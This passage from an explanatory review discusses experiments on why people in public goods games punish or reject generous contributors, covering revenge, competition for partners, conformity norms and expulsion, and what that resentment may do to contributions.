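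Antisocial punishment may reduce giving by making it less effective to fine low contributors. Low contributors usually gave more after being fined, but Herrmann and colleagues found that this response was weaker in cities with more antisocial punishment. A free rider has little reason to raise their contribution to the group's average if members who already give that much are fined too.

Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. There was clear evidence in seven cities, and weaker evidence in two more, that people punished more antisocially after being punished in the previous round. Punishment was anonymous, so they had to guess who had punished them, and a high contributor was the obvious guess. A steady contributor might therefore suffer retaliation without ever having punished anyone. Envy of the contributor's earnings is a poor explanation, because whoever contributes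 most earns least before any punishment.

### How often people single out the most generous member

"Antisocial" punishment includes fining someone who gave as much as the punisher. In most of the cities, antisocial punishment fell as the target's contribution rose, so some punishers may have been trying to get middling contributors to give more. Groups of four are also too small to show whether people treat the highest contributor differently from other high contributors.

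Kuběna and colleagues studied 118 players in groups of twelve that changed after every round. Punishment fell as contributions rose, up to about the top quarter of the group, and then increased again. The highest contributors received 0.31 penalty marks on average, compared with 0.16 for others above the median. They received 0.47 when their contribution was far above the rest. The average player received about 1.6 marks a round, so even the most conspicuous giver was punished lightly compared with a free rider. Twenty-five players punished high contributors unduly, and 15 of them punished the highest contributor at least once. These punishers gave less than other players.

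In another experiment, *New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment* (2011), participants stated in advance how they would punish different contributions. Their antisocial punishment was not aimed specifically at high contributors. People may dislike a conspicuous giver more in a live game, but the two results together suggest that the extra punishment for being the most generous is small when nothing else is at stake.

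Field evidence is harder to interpret. In *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, residents of one lowland community were more likely to punish people with a wide reputation for generosity. Some of those people may have been wealthy people whom some in the community considered generous and others considered selfish.

### Competing to be chosen

If people punish generous members to avoid looking bad, they should do it more when looking bad does them more harm. Pleasant and Barclay (2018), in *Why hate the good guy*, tested this with a public goods game that included punishment. In one condition, participants also competed to be chosen as a partner in a later trust game, where a good reputation could earn them money. The other condition had no later game.

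Participants punished high contributors more when they were competing. Differences in contributions and confusion about the rules could not explain the gap. The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Making Us Look Bad!* reports that the researchers also checked whether people who had been fined were retaliating. This experiment is the best evidence that comparison causes some of the hostility, because the researchers changed the incentive to compare well with others instead of asking people about their motives.

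Bystanders' behaviour fits the same account. *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties* (Bone, Silva and Raihani, 2014) found that people outside the group punish defectors but not people who merely behave unusually. *No good deed goes unpunished* (Raihani and Power, 2021) points out that outsiders cannot contribute, so they don't look stingy beside a generous member. But outsiders also have no fines to avenge, so this evidence cannot show whether group members punish generous contributors because they look stingy by comparison or because they want revenge.

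*Why Hate the Good Guy* calls the punishment a "social strategy", but it may be less calculated than that suggests. In *The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024), participants memorised numbers while they played. Those with the heavier load engaged in more antisocial punishment, but did not punish free riders any more or less. People may be quick to resent someone who makes them look bad, and may have to think to stop themselves from punishing that person.

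The second complaint in Parks and Stone's study, that the generous member was too different, also has some experimental support. In Irwin and Horne's *A normative explanation of antisocial punishment*, a simulated member gave either much more or much less than everyone else. The amounts were 90 percent and 10 percent, in groups that averaged 50, according to Newswise's *Big givers get punished for being nonconformists Baylor study shows*. A norm about what people typically gave encouraged participants to punish the generous member but did not make them harsher on the stingy one.

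The prisoner's dilemma study *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* varied how common cooperation was and found that cooperators were punished more when cooperation was common, the opposite of what we would expect if people punished them only for not conforming. It suggests that the pressure to conform may be greater in groups than in pairs. The two results lead to different predictions about how an ungenerous group would treat a lone steady contributor.

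### Why other steady contributors had a better reception

Other experiments found little sign of such resentment. Many of Weber and Murnighan's participants considered the steadily contributing "PhD student" influential, which is at least a sign of respect. In Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman's *Cooperation Under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment* (2004), group members could vote to expel one another, and they expelled only the lowest contributors.

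The voting experiment and Parks and Stone's study were both about getting rid of people, but their results differ sharply. One likely reason is that the contributors in the voting experiment took their share like everyone else. Another is that removing a contributor reduces the other members' earnings. In a linear game with an MPCR of 0.4, each of them loses 8 tokens a round if a free rider replaces someone who always gives 20. Most accounts of Parks and Stone's study say that students only stated a preference, which would have cost them nothing, although Raihani and Power describe votes after each round.

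Studies of how people judge generosity also suggest that taking nothing for oneself is part of what people dislike. Kawamura and Kusumi (2020) found that people thought less well of someone who gave away unusually large amounts than of someone who was modestly generous. Oda reports in *Does Perception of Relational Mobility Affect the Evaluation of Norm-Deviant Altruism* that Japanese participants preferred someone who divided money equally to someone who gave it all away, and notes that Kawamura and Kusumi found a stronger tendency of this kind in Japan than in the United States. Neither study compared the extreme giver with someone who shared the money but contributed unusually often, who would be more like a steady contributor.

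Competition probably matters too. Weber and Murnighan's participants were not competing for a place in a later game, so a generous groupmate did not threaten their prospects. They also could not fine or expel anyone. Some may have resented the steady contributor for raising the standard and still given more to try to meet it.

Kim (2019), in *Different Reactions to Deviant Group Members in the Public Goods Dilemma*, likewise argues that the conditions of the group's task could explain why people favour generous deviants in some studies and reject them in others. But no experiment described here varied all the likely causes together, so their relative importance is uncertain.

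### What resentment does to contributions

Parks and Stone's published findings concern whom people wanted in the group, and the studies of extreme givers measured only liking and respect, so they cannot show whether a steady contributor makes others give less. Herrmann and colleagues measured contributions, but let participants decide how much to give and whom to punish. Their results therefore show what tends to happen in groups that punish high contributors, but not what happens when someone who always contributes joins one.

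Pleasant and Barclay's main finding is about punishment rather than contributions. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the researchers think players punished the most generous members to make them give less. An unconditional cooperator would by definition keep giving, so punishment could reduce contributions only by deterring ordinary players who might otherwise have followed. In Herrmann's game, a conditional cooperator with a groupmate who always contributes would normally lose 6 tokens by raising a contribution from 10 tokens to 20. If the increase also attracted two deduction points, the loss would double to 12.

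Competition for partners can also increase giving, because people can look better by contributing more as well as by making others look worse. The power to exclude people can increase giving for a similar reason. In the experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues, contributions rose to nearly 100 percent of endowments under the threat of expulsion and dropped sharply in the last round, when the threat had gone. A steady contributor's effect on such a group should depend heavily on whether members use their power against those who give least or those who give most.

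Resentment may also discourage the contributors. Parks told Washington State University that he did not know whether rejected members would say "enough already" and give up, or try even harder. Many steady contributors are probably conditional cooperators, and fines or hostility could make them stop.
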